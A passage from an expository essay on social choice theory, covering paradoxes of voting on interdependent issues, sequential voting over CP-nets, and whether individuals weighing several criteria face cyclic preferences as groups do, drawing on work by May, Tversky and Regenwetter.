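| Mia white, Dan blue | 0.41 | 0.11 |
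| Mia blue, Dan white | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Both blue | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Both white | 0.05 | 0.34 |

Both columns give the same individual scores for blue, 0.54 for Mia and 0.57 for Dan, so framing invariance holds for the individuals. It fails for the group because the two outcomes in which they differ rank highest when Mia is taken first, while the two in which they match rank highest when Dan is taken first. Whoever comes second gets the outcomes they prefer, just as in Peleg's procedure, where one person sees the other's shirt before choosing.

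## Voting on issues that depend on one another

Mia and Dan each decide about one shirt, but the members of a committee or an electorate usually decide every issue together, often by voting on one issue at a time. Each vote gives the group a local ranking, but the winning answers may not go well together.

### Three projects that nobody wants together

Suppose three village councillors vote yes or no on a swimming pool, a library and a playground. YYN means building the pool and the library but not the playground. The village can afford any two projects, but building all three would bankrupt it.

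| Place | First councillor | Second councillor | Third councillor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YYN | YNY | NYY |
| 2 | YNY | NYY | YYN |
| 3 | NYY | YYN | YNY |
| 4–6 | one project | one project | one project |
| 7 | NNN | NNN | NNN |
| 8 | YYY | YYY | YYY |

If each councillor votes for the projects in her favourite plan, every project wins by two votes to one. The council then builds all three, the outcome every councillor ranks last. The rankings come from *A problem with referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000).

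In *The paradox of multiple elections*, Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) study a milder problem, in which the winning combination is the one the fewest people voted for. In an earlier draft, Brams and colleagues show that every majority cycle is a case of this problem. For example, we can turn the three friends' holiday into three yes/no questions: is the sea better than the mountains, are the mountains better than the city, and is the city better than the sea? Ana answers YYN, Ben NYY and Cleo YNY. The majority answers YYY, which is a cycle, so nobody with transitive preferences could have given that answer.

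If the councillors voted on whole plans instead, they would avoid YYY but still wouldn't get a majority ranking. Their rankings of the top three plans follow the same pattern as those of the holiday destinations, so majorities prefer YYN to YNY, YNY to NYY, and NYY to YYN.

### What separate ballots leave out

The councillors' preferences are not separable, because each wants a further project only if the other two don't both go ahead. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, in *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, give the example of a voter whose first choice is longer prison sentences and new prisons to hold the extra inmates. Her second choice is neither, her third is new prisons alone, and her last is longer sentences alone. She wants to vote yes on each proposition if the other passes and no if the other fails, but she has to mark both before she knows either result. With three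 yes/no issues, only 384 of the 40,320 strict rankings give a voter a preferred answer on each issue that doesn't depend on the other results.

When the best vote on one issue depends on what happens to the others, voters face what Ahn and Oliveros (2012) call an exposure problem in *Combinatorial Voting*. A councillor who votes for her favourite plan is optimistic about the other results. Her yes to the library makes sense if the playground fails, as she hopes, but not if the pool and the playground both pass.

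Counting the issues separately also makes an assumption about her lower choices. Brams and colleagues prove that this method is equivalent to scoring whole plans, where each ballot gives a plan one point for every issue on which they agree and subtracts one for every issue on which they differ. The three councillors' ballots give YYY a total of 3 points, each two-project plan 1, each one-project plan −1, and NNN −3. A vote for two projects thus counts as fairly strong support for all three.

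This scoring is harmless if people actually rank plans by how many features they share with their favourite. *Voting in Combinatorial Domains* (Lang and Xia, 2016) reports a result by Laffond and Lainé that, in this case, separate majority votes never produce an outcome when there is another that everyone prefers.

Separability alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose money is no problem, but each councillor lives next to the site of a different project. The first objects to the playground, the second to the library and the third to the pool. Each wants the other two projects but would give up both to stop the one next door. Their preferences are now separable, and they cast the same ballots as before. YYY wins again, although all three councillors would rather build nothing.

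The first and second councillors could trade votes, each agreeing to oppose the project the other objects to. Only the pool would then go ahead, which is the third councillor's worst outcome. Lacy and Niou find that vote-trading prevents a group from choosing an outcome that everyone ranks last, and that such trades are easier in legislatures than in referendums.

A different voting rule for each issue wouldn't help. Benoît and Kornhauser proved that with three or more issues and separable preferences, any method that decides the issues separately, except letting one person decide everything, will sometimes choose an outcome that everyone likes less than some other possible outcome.

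### Ballots from Los Angeles

Brams and colleagues looked for these problems in the ballots of 1,684,786 people in Los Angeles County who voted on at least one of California's 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. They focused on three environmental measures, each of which would have authorised borrowing. In the county, the forest measure passed by 48.7% to 43.9%, the water measure failed by 42.2% to 43.8%, and the parks measure passed by 45.7% to 42.1%. The remaining voters abstained. The winning combination was therefore YNY, but four others had more direct support:

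| Forests, water, parks | Ballots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YYY | 430,807 | 25.8% |
| NNN | 422,916 | 25.3% |
| YNN | 129,729 | 7.8% |
| NYY | 128,153 | 7.7% |
| YNY | 99,176 | 5.9% |

Brams and colleagues also tried two methods that count votes for whole combinations and treat abstentions in different ways. YYY won under both.

Brams and colleagues call YNY a dubious compromise, but we can't tell from the ballots whether it was, because they show at most each voter's favourite. YNY and YYY differ only on water. If everyone's preferences were separable, more people would have preferred YNY to YYY than the reverse. YNY looks worse if many NNN voters wanted all or nothing and would have preferred YYY to a mixture. But Brams and colleagues suspect that most people who voted YYY or NNN didn't have strongly dependent preferences.

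Brams and colleagues also found that nobody in the county voted for the winning combination on all 28 propositions. There were about 268 million possible combinations, which makes this result less surprising.

One recommendation for two or three related propositions is to let voters rank the combinations or approve as many of them as they like. Someone would have to decide which propositions belong together, and with more than three propositions there are soon too many combinations to manage.

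### Deciding the issues in a safe order

A group can avoid some of these problems by announcing the result on each issue before voting on the next. In *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains*, Lang and Xia (2009) say that people can vote this way without guessing the results of later votes if the issues can be put in an order such that every voter's preference about each issue depends only on earlier ones. For example, if diners' choice of wine depends on the main course, but not the reverse, they can vote on the main course first.

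This condition is much weaker than separability, though still restrictive. Suppose a group first decides a yes/no question and then chooses among ten options. By Lang and Xia's formulas, the condition allows at least 180 times as many rankings as separability does, but still only one in 512 of all strict rankings. The same order of issues must also work for every voter. Lang and Xia think this is reasonable in some settings, such as electing a president before a vice-president.

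When the condition holds, voters need only the relevant lines of the tables in their CP-nets, not complete rankings. If the issues are yes/no and the number of voters is odd, we can also build a CP-net for the group by taking a majority vote on every line. This CP-net has no loops, because each issue depends only on issues earlier in the shared order. By Boutilier and colleagues' theorem on acyclic networks, at least one complete ranking fits the group's CP-net, with the outcome of the sequential vote at the top.

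Lang and Xia prove that sequential majority voting on yes/no issues also finds the Condorcet winner if one exists. This is the outcome that beats every other in a majority vote between the two. Suppose it is fish with white wine. That beats meat with white wine. Preferences about the main course don't depend on the wine, so the same majority votes for fish. Fish with white wine also beats fish with red, so a majority then votes for white. The same argument works for any number of issues.

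The converse fails, as an example of theirs shows. We can tell it as five people voting on a pool and a tennis court:

| Place | Two voters | One voter | Two voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pool only | both | court only |
| 2 | neither | pool only | neither |
| 3 | both | court only | both |
| 4 | court only | neither | pool only |

All five voters have separable preferences, so any voting order is safe. The pool and the court each win by three votes to two, yet four of the five voters would rather have neither than both. There is no Condorcet winner, because a majority prefers both to the pool alone, the pool alone to neither, and neither to both. This mismatch can't occur if everyone ranks outcomes lexicographically in the order of the votes, so that the first issue always matters most, but these voters disagree about which issue matters most.

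### Which properties survive

Lang and Xia also ask whether good properties of the rules for individual issues carry over to the whole sequence:

| Property | Meaning | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | It doesn't matter who casts which vote | Yes |
| Consistency | If two separate groups would choose the same outcome, they also choose it together | Yes |
| Strong monotonicity | If voters move some outcomes up, the winner stays the same or is one of those outcomes | Yes |
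| Monotonicity | Moving the winner up never makes it lose | Depends only on the last rule |
| Neutrality | The rule treats all outcomes alike | No |
| Participation | Nobody does better by staying at home | No |
| Efficiency | No other outcome is better for everyone | No |

Monotonicity depends only on the last rule because the order condition limits how a voter can move a single outcome. If she moves one outcome up and her ranking still meets the condition, her preference can have changed only on the final issue.

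We can illustrate the failure of participation with a vote on dinner. Two diners choose fish, meat or pasta by giving 3 points to their first choice, 2 to their second and none to their third. They then choose the wine by majority. Both rank fish first and meat second, and want white wine with fish and red with anything else, so they get fish with white. A third diner joins who ranks meat first, pasta second and fish last. He always wants white wine, and he cares more about the wine than the food. Meat now beats fish by 7 points to 6, and the other two choose red to go with it. The third diner likes this meal less than the fish with white he would have had if he hadn't voted.

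Sequential voting can also reward dishonesty, although a single majority vote between two options doesn't. Suppose three people vote on a pool and then on a car park. The first wants both, but would rather have only the car park than only the pool. The second wants the pool and the third doesn't, and each wants the car park only if there is no pool. If all three vote honestly, they get the pool and no car park. If the first voter votes against the pool instead, the pool is rejected and all three then vote for the car park. She prefers this result to getting only the pool.

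Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) show that when voters act strategically, sequential voting can still produce paradoxical results, and that changing the order of the issues can't always prevent them.

### Dependencies that run in opposite directions

No voting order is safe if one person's view of the first issue depends on the second, and another's view of the second depends on the first. Suppose the three friends are choosing between lunch and dinner, and between the garden and the kitchen. Ana prefers lunch, and wants the garden for lunch but the kitchen for dinner. Ben prefers the garden, and wants dinner if they eat there but lunch if they eat in the kitchen. Cleo wants the kitchen and dinner, whatever the others choose.

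| Question | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where, for lunch? | garden | garden | kitchen | garden |
| Where, for dinner? | kitchen | garden | kitchen | kitchen |
| When, in the garden? | lunch | dinner | dinner | dinner |
| When, in the kitchen? | lunch | lunch | dinner | lunch |

Each friend has an acyclic CP-net, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, as Mia and Dan's do. A majority prefers dinner in the garden to lunch in the garden, dinner in the kitchen to dinner in the garden, lunch in the kitchen to dinner in the kitchen, and lunch in the garden to lunch in the kitchen.

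The friends can still vote in sequence, but somebody has to vote on the first issue without knowing the result of the second, on which her preference depends. If everyone is optimistic, they have dinner in the kitchen when they settle the time first and in the garden when they settle the place first. As with the holiday, whoever sets the order can affect the result.

Lacy and Niou show that sequential voting never selects an outcome that loses to every other outcome. Lang and Xia reply that this holds only because voters know all the other results when they decide the last issue, so the guarantee means less as the number of issues grows. In their three-issue example, optimistic voters choose an outcome that loses to six of the seven others, and every voter prefers four of those six to the chosen outcome.

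Lang and Xia's later chapter describes a method that needs no shared order. It builds a group CP-net line by line, as we did for the friends, and looks for outcomes that beat every outcome that differs from them on only one issue. There may be one such outcome, several, or none, as in the friends' case.

### Comparing whole outcomes

In 2004, Rossi, Venable and Walsh proposed combining people's CP-nets by voting, without merging their tables. Each person uses her own CP-net to vote on whether one complete outcome is better than another. A collection of CP-nets for *m* people is called an mCP-net. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (Lukasiewicz and Malizia, 2018) studies two of the ways Rossi, Venable and Walsh proposed to count the votes. Under the Pareto rule, one outcome beats another if everyone prefers it, and under the majority rule, if more than half do.

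In Lukasiewicz and Malizia's example, Alice, Bob and Chuck choose between meat and fish and between red and white wine. All three prefer meat with red to fish with red, so both the Pareto and majority readings rule out fish with red. The Pareto reading allows meat with white because no other dinner is better for all three, but the majority reading rules it out because Alice and Chuck prefer red with their meat. Meat with red beats every other dinner by majority, but no dinner beats all the others unanimously.

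Both readings run into familiar difficulties with group rankings. Ana, Ben and Cleo don't all rank any pair of meals the same way, so the Pareto reading leaves all four meals unranked relative to one another. On the majority reading, every meal loses to at least one other.

Lukasiewicz and Malizia say that comparing whole outcomes makes a group immune to the paradoxes of voting issue by issue, but this is true only of comparisons that the CP-nets contain. In the example of the councillors who each object to the project next door, the first councillor's CP-net records that she wants the pool and the library but not the playground. It doesn't record how much more the playground matters to her than the other two projects, so it can't compare YYY (building all three) with NNN (building none). The other councillors' CP-nets can't either. On the majority reading, YYY is therefore the only plan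 that no other plan beats, although all three councillors would rather build nothing.

Comparing whole outcomes can also take a lot of computation. Lukasiewicz and Malizia's results cover acyclic CP-nets with yes/no issues in which, whenever one outcome beats another, a reasonably short sequence of improving changes leads from the worse outcome to the better one. The voters need not share an order of the issues.

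| Question | Pareto reading | Majority reading |
|---|---|---|
| Does this outcome beat that one? | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is this outcome unbeaten? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Is any outcome unbeaten? | Always yes | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this outcome beat all others? | Logarithmic memory | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does any outcome beat all others? | Polynomial time | Π₂ᵖ-hard |

A co-NP-complete problem is as hard as any problem for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is no. The classes Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ are one level higher, and their hardest problems are probably harder still. They contain questions that combine "there is" with "for every", such as whether there is an outcome that survives every challenge.

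The last three questions are easy on the Pareto reading. Any person's favourite outcome is unbeaten, since she would vote against replacing it. An outcome can beat all others unanimously only if it is everyone's favourite, and the forward sweep finds each person's favourite quickly. These shortcuts don't work for majority voting, because one person's objection doesn't settle a comparison.

These are worst-case results, and a group may not need an exact answer. *Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets* (2023) looks for approximate ones. According to Lang and Xia, exact methods must either restrict which preferences voters may have or require prohibitive amounts of communication and computation.

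## Whether an individual is better placed than a group

A committee has to combine its members' rankings, and one person often has several rankings to combine too. Someone looking for a flat may rank the options one way by rent, another way by size and a third by distance from work. Hedden and Nebel (2024) suggest treating each such dimension like an individual with preferences, so that we can apply social choice theory. If the comparison holds, the theorems about groups also apply to a single person. Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, questioned the common assumption that these theorems don't matter much for individuals.

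### Three marriage partners

The mathematician Kenneth May thought that cycles were to be expected in individuals. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people who judge options by many criteria will often have circular preferences. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
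|---|---|---|---|
| X | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| Y | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| Z | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

X beats Y on intelligence and wealth, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and wealth. This is the same pattern as the three friends' holiday rankings, with criteria in place of friends. A student who always chose the partner who was better on more criteria would therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Seventeen of the 62 students had these preferences, and none had the opposite cycle. If the cycles had come from careless answers, some students would probably have had the opposite one. The other 45 gave transitive answers.

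The philosopher Larry Temkin thinks transitivity can fail only if an option's value changes with what we compare it to. *Sources of Transitivity* argues that majority rule over several dimensions is enough to make it fail. X's intelligence, looks and wealth stay the same whoever the other candidate is, and the cycle still occurs.

### Arrow's conditions for criteria

We can restate each of Arrow's conditions for one person with several criteria:

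| Condition | What it requires of one person | Reply open to her |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Her method works however the criteria rank the options | Her criteria are fixed, or she can revise them |
| Social ordering | Her overall preference is always a total ordering | None, if she wants a complete ranking |
| Weak Pareto | An option that is better by every criterion is better overall | None that she is likely to want |
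| Independence | Her preference between two options depends only on which of them each criterion favours | She can weigh the criteria |
| Non-dictatorship | No criterion always prevails over the others | She can let one prevail |

With at least three options, no method meets all five conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow and Hervé Raynaud applied the framework to industrial decisions in a 1986 book, and others have applied it to engineering design and to choosing between scientific theories.

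The most natural reply is that the flat-hunter can weigh her criteria. She might pay £50 a month more to live ten minutes closer to work, but not £200 more. This weighing uses the size of each difference, whereas Arrow's independence condition lets her use only the direction. Committee members could also report how strongly they feel, but they would then have to agree on how to compare one member's feelings with another's. The flat-hunter doesn't need anyone else's agreement, and she wrongs no one if she gives rent too much weight.

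This reply works only for people who can weigh their criteria. Musialik and Musialik (2019), in *Multiple Utility Concepts*, point out that anyone who gives two values weights has already put them on a common scale. The clarinettist who can't compare an orchestra post with a job in law has no such scale, and telling her to weigh the two careers doesn't give her one. Sen suggested that a person with both a selfish ranking and a moral one might also rank those rankings. Musialik and Musialik regard this as a return to a single ordering, which is a drawback for a theory of several independent values. It would still give a complete ranking to someone who wants one, as long as she really has a preference between her rankings.

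An individual can also let one criterion dominate. A parent buying a car might always choose the safer one and consider price only when two cars are equally safe. This is a lexicographic order, and it meets all Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship. A committee run this way would be unfair to every member but the dictator, but the parent's ranking is not unfair to price, because price has no interests. The parent may still be unwise, since he would pay any amount for a tiny improvement in safety.

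The remaining replies concern unrestricted domain. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a moral criterion, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options in only one way. A method for weighing moral reasons therefore needn't cope with every possible combination of rankings. This is a good reply to Arrow's theorem, but it doesn't prevent cycles. May's three partners produce a cycle with a single, fixed combination of rankings.

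However, a person can change which criteria she uses, while a committee can't respond to a disagreement by deciding that one of its members shouldn't matter. If one of May's students decided that wealth shouldn't matter, Y would be better than Z on both remaining criteria, and X would tie with each of them. The cycle would disappear, but her preferences still wouldn't form a total ordering, because in a total ordering X can't tie with both Y and Z if Y is better than Z.

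### A game inside one person

Kavka took the comparison with groups further. As Musialik and Musialik describe his account, a person sometimes consists of several subagents, each trying to promote one value, and her choice is the outcome of a game between them. Musialik and Musialik think this explains how she can choose between values that have no common scale, because the players in a game don't need one.

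One of Kavka's examples is an internal Prisoner's Dilemma. For instance, a woman may care about both her health and her career. Her concern for her health determines whether she goes for a long or a short run in the morning, and her concern for her career determines whether she works late. If she takes the long run and works late, she is too tired to benefit much from either.

| Place | By health | By career |
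|---|---|---|
| 1 | long run, home at six | short run, works late |
| 2 | short run, home at six | short run, home at six |
| 3 | long run, works late | long run, works late |
| 4 | short run, works late | long run, home at six |

A long morning run is better for her health whether or not she works late, and working late is better for her career however far she runs. If she chooses her run only for her health and her working hours only for her career, she goes for a long run and works late, although a short run and an early finish would be better for both her health and her career.

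Unlike two prisoners in separate cells, she makes both decisions, so she can fix this just by noticing that her criteria agree. The game describes her well if she never considers the day as a whole, and many people probably don't. Even then, it gives her only a choice, not a ranking, and the choice depends on the rules of the game. For example, if her concern for health decided the evening as well as the morning, she would go for a long run and be home at six.

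### Tversky's gambles

May's students chose among people they would never meet. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, looked for cycles in choices with real money at stake. He used five gambles, each of which paid the stated sum or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

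The cards gave the prizes as numbers but showed the chances of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose the gamble with the larger prize when the two were neighbours, but the one with the better chance of winning when they were far apart.

Tversky first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair 20 times. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and five of these were statistically significant by Tversky's test. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but e over a 85%. Another described the expected rule almost exactly, but when asked whether it could lead to intransitive choices, he said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

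In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants. Applicants with higher intelligence scores had lower scores for emotional stability and social skills. Fifteen of 36 students passed a similar screening, and about 31% of their triples of choices were cyclic. Tversky calculated that about 20% would have been cyclic by chance if the students' underlying preferences had been transitive.

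Someone who gives each option a total score and compares the totals always has transitive preferences. But people often compare options one criterion at a time, decide how much each difference matters, and add up the advantages and disadvantages. Tversky also proved that with three or more criteria, this method guarantees transitive preferences only if the importance of a difference is proportional to its size, once the person has put each criterion on a suitable scale. With two criteria, it is enough that the person treats differences on both in the same way, apart from a change of unit.

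To see why, suppose we give each of May's partners 2, 1 or 0 points for first, second or third place on each criterion. X has 2 for intelligence, 0 for looks and 1 for wealth. Y has 1, 2 and 0, and Z has 0, 1 and 2. If a lead's importance is proportional to its size, all three tie with 3 points each. Suppose instead that a two-point lead matters four times as much as a one-point lead. Y's lead over X in looks then counts for 4, while X's leads in intelligence and wealth count for 1 each, so Y beats X. Similarly, Z beats Y and X beats Z. If every lead counts the same whatever its size, we get May's cycle, which runs the other way. In each case the person uses all the information and can say exactly how much every lead matters. Being able to weigh criteria is therefore not enough for a complete ranking, because she must also weigh them in constant proportions.

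### Cycles or changes of mind

People who face the same choice repeatedly don't always choose the same way, which makes Tversky's results harder to interpret. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a professor who meets a student three times a week, each time after teaching in a different building, and always chooses whichever of two places is closer to that building. Over the term she chooses the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. Her ranking on any given day is transitive, but her choices over the term form a majority cycle, with days in place of voters.

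Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether a person's choices could come from a changing mixture of strict rankings. This hypothesis puts limits on the proportions. For any three options,

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

where P is the proportion of times the person chooses the first option over the second. Tversky's student with the 85% preference for e over a also chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60%. If he had a ranking every time, he preferred c to a at most 30% of the time and e to c at most 40%. For at least the remaining 30% he must have preferred a to e. He actually chose a over e only 15% of the time, or in three choices out of 20 instead of at least six. But with so few choices this could easily be chance, and the test of all his data gives a p-value of 0.34.

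Regenwetter and colleagues find that only one of Tversky's eight students departed significantly from the mixture model. They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using an updated version of Tversky's gambles, a second set of cash gambles, and a set with prizes such as books and film rentals. Only one student departed significantly from the model, on both sets of cash gambles but not on the set with other prizes. They also reanalysed 107 sets of pooled answers from other studies, including May's. Twelve fell outside the limits, four of them significantly, which is about as many as chance would produce.

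The pooled results are weak evidence about May's students, because pooling keeps the share who chose X over Y but discards the fact that 17 of them each gave all three answers in the cycle. The results from individuals are more persuasive, though researchers have disagreed about Tversky's data. Iverson and Falmagne found in 1985 that only one of his violations was significant when tested correctly. Myung and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2005, using a Bayesian comparison that did not include the mixture model. *Transitive Mate Preferences* reports a more recent experiment on a subject close to May's, in which people chose repeatedly between potential romantic partners. Four transitive models all fitted their choices better than four models that allowed cycles.

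Someone's choices can fit the mixture model even if their preferences aren't transitive. A person with a fixed cyclic preference who chose against it a third of the time would produce the same proportions as the professor. So the experiments show that cyclic preferences are harder to demonstrate than Tversky's readers assumed, and probably uncommon, but they don't show that nobody has them.

Even if every apparent cycle is a change of mind, an individual is not much closer than a group to having a single ranking. The professor has three rankings, one for each of her teaching days, Monday, Wednesday and Friday. To choose one place for the whole term, she would have to combine them, and a majority vote across the three rankings would fail just as it did for the three friends.

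### Ranking against a fixed set

We can always extract a transitive ranking from cyclic preferences by changing how we compare the options. Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, scores each option by its average margin over the members of a chosen reference set. Since every option gets one number, the scores can't form a cycle. Suppose a student follows May's cycle, and count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a comparison of an option with itself as 0:

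| Reference set | X | Y | Z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | 0 | −1 | 1 | Z, X, Y |
| Y alone | 1 | 0 | −1 | X, Y, Z |
| Z alone | −1 | 1 | 0 | Y, Z, X |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | all tie |

Each reference set gives a transitive ranking, but the rankings differ. Klimenko proves that if every reference set gives the same ranking, the original preferences must be transitive. The cycle therefore still matters, because it makes the ranking depend on which reference set is used.

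Klimenko uses this to answer the charge that people with cyclic preferences can't choose. Preferences between pairs specify what to choose from two options, but not what to choose from all three. To choose from all three, a person can rank each option against the whole menu. Suppose the student prefers X to Y by 3 points, Y to Z by 3 points, and Z to X by 1 point. Against all three, X scores 0.67, Y scores 0 and Z scores −0.67, so she chooses X. If Y is removed, she chooses Z.

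That seems a defensible way to choose, but it violates independence, since the order of X and Z depends on whether Y is included. She also has to decide which set of options to use. Klimenko mentions a shopper who might judge a product against generally popular models, not just those in the shop. Two shoppers with identical pairwise preferences could then rank the same products differently.

### Building one utility function from inconsistent preferences

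Another approach looks for the utility function that best fits everything a person has said. One method of this kind uses weighted least squares. Each statement has a weight *w*, and for a statement that compares two options, the method tries to make the better one exactly *w* higher. It chooses the function U that minimises the sum, over all her statements, of

w × (w − (U(better) − U(worse)))²

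If a statement ranks several options, the method averages the squared errors over its pairs, so that long statements don't count for more merely because they are long.

Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, each with weight 1. The method puts A 2 points above C. If she adds that she prefers A to C, also with weight 1, the gap shrinks to 1.33, because the new statement implies a gap of only 1. This is more sensible than giving each statement its own utility function and adding them up, which would widen the gap even though the new preference already followed from the first two.

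The weight does two jobs. It sets how far apart two options should be, and how much it matters to get that distance right. The method uses one number for both because, in people, strong preferences and important ones usually seem to go together. If we separate the two jobs, we can see how much May's cycle leaves undetermined:

| Distances (X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X) | Importance of each | U(X) | U(Y) | U(Z) |
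|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 | 1.6 | 0 | −1.6 |
| 3, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 3, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 10 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

The same three preferences can produce a three-way tie, the order X, Y, Z, or the order Z, Y, X. The third row matches the result of scoring each option against the full menu, because that method gives the least-squares answer when every comparison has equal weight. The last row describes someone who only slightly prefers Z to X but is much surer of that than of her other preferences. A person's cycle doesn't determine which row describes her, so someone has to ask her.

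Missing comparisons cause a different problem. If she prefers A to C and B to D, but has not compared any option in one pair with any option in the other, the method places the two pairs on one scale by giving them the same average. If both preferences have the same weight, A then ties with B, although she has never compared them.

*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* studies how to repair preferences that violate the standard axioms of expected utility. One reason it gives is that an AI assistant may have to learn what a person with inconsistent preferences wants. Its example is someone addicted to gambling, who cares about money but has cyclic preferences that lead to predictable losses at the casino.

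The study compares two repairs. The first finds the strict rankings that require adding or removing the fewest pairwise preferences. For May's cycle, it returns XYZ, YZX and ZXY, since each reverses just one preference. The second is a form of the Hodge decomposition used earlier for Mia and Dan. It gives every stated preference equal weight and minimises squared errors. For May's cycle, it returns a three-way tie.

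Such ambiguity is common. The study counted every possible pattern of preferences and gaps among a few options. With three options, only 28% of patterns had a single closest ranking, and with five, only 10% did. On average, a pattern of five options had more than nine equally close rankings. Finding the closest rankings is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm can always do it in polynomial time, whereas the least-squares repair takes polynomial time.

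Either repair can also change preferences that were already consistent. Someone might rank fruit consistently and dairy products consistently, but be inconsistent about food as a whole. Ideally, a repair would keep her ranking of fruit, but neither method guarantees this. With five options, the fewest-changes method preserved such consistent parts about 97% of the time on average, and least squares about 93%. For preferences between lotteries, where people make mistakes like those in the Allais gambles, the study found no satisfactory repair.

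Suppose the gambler prefers the casino to an evening at home, an evening at home to a late shift at work, and the late shift to the casino. Reversing any one of these preferences gives a consistent ranking. One of the three resulting rankings puts the casino first and another puts it last. Each requires only one reversal, so an assistant can't choose between them by counting changes and would have to ask him which preference he would rather give up. He has the authority to answer for himself, while no committee member has the authority to answer for the others, but his answer may depend on whether he is asked before or after gambling.
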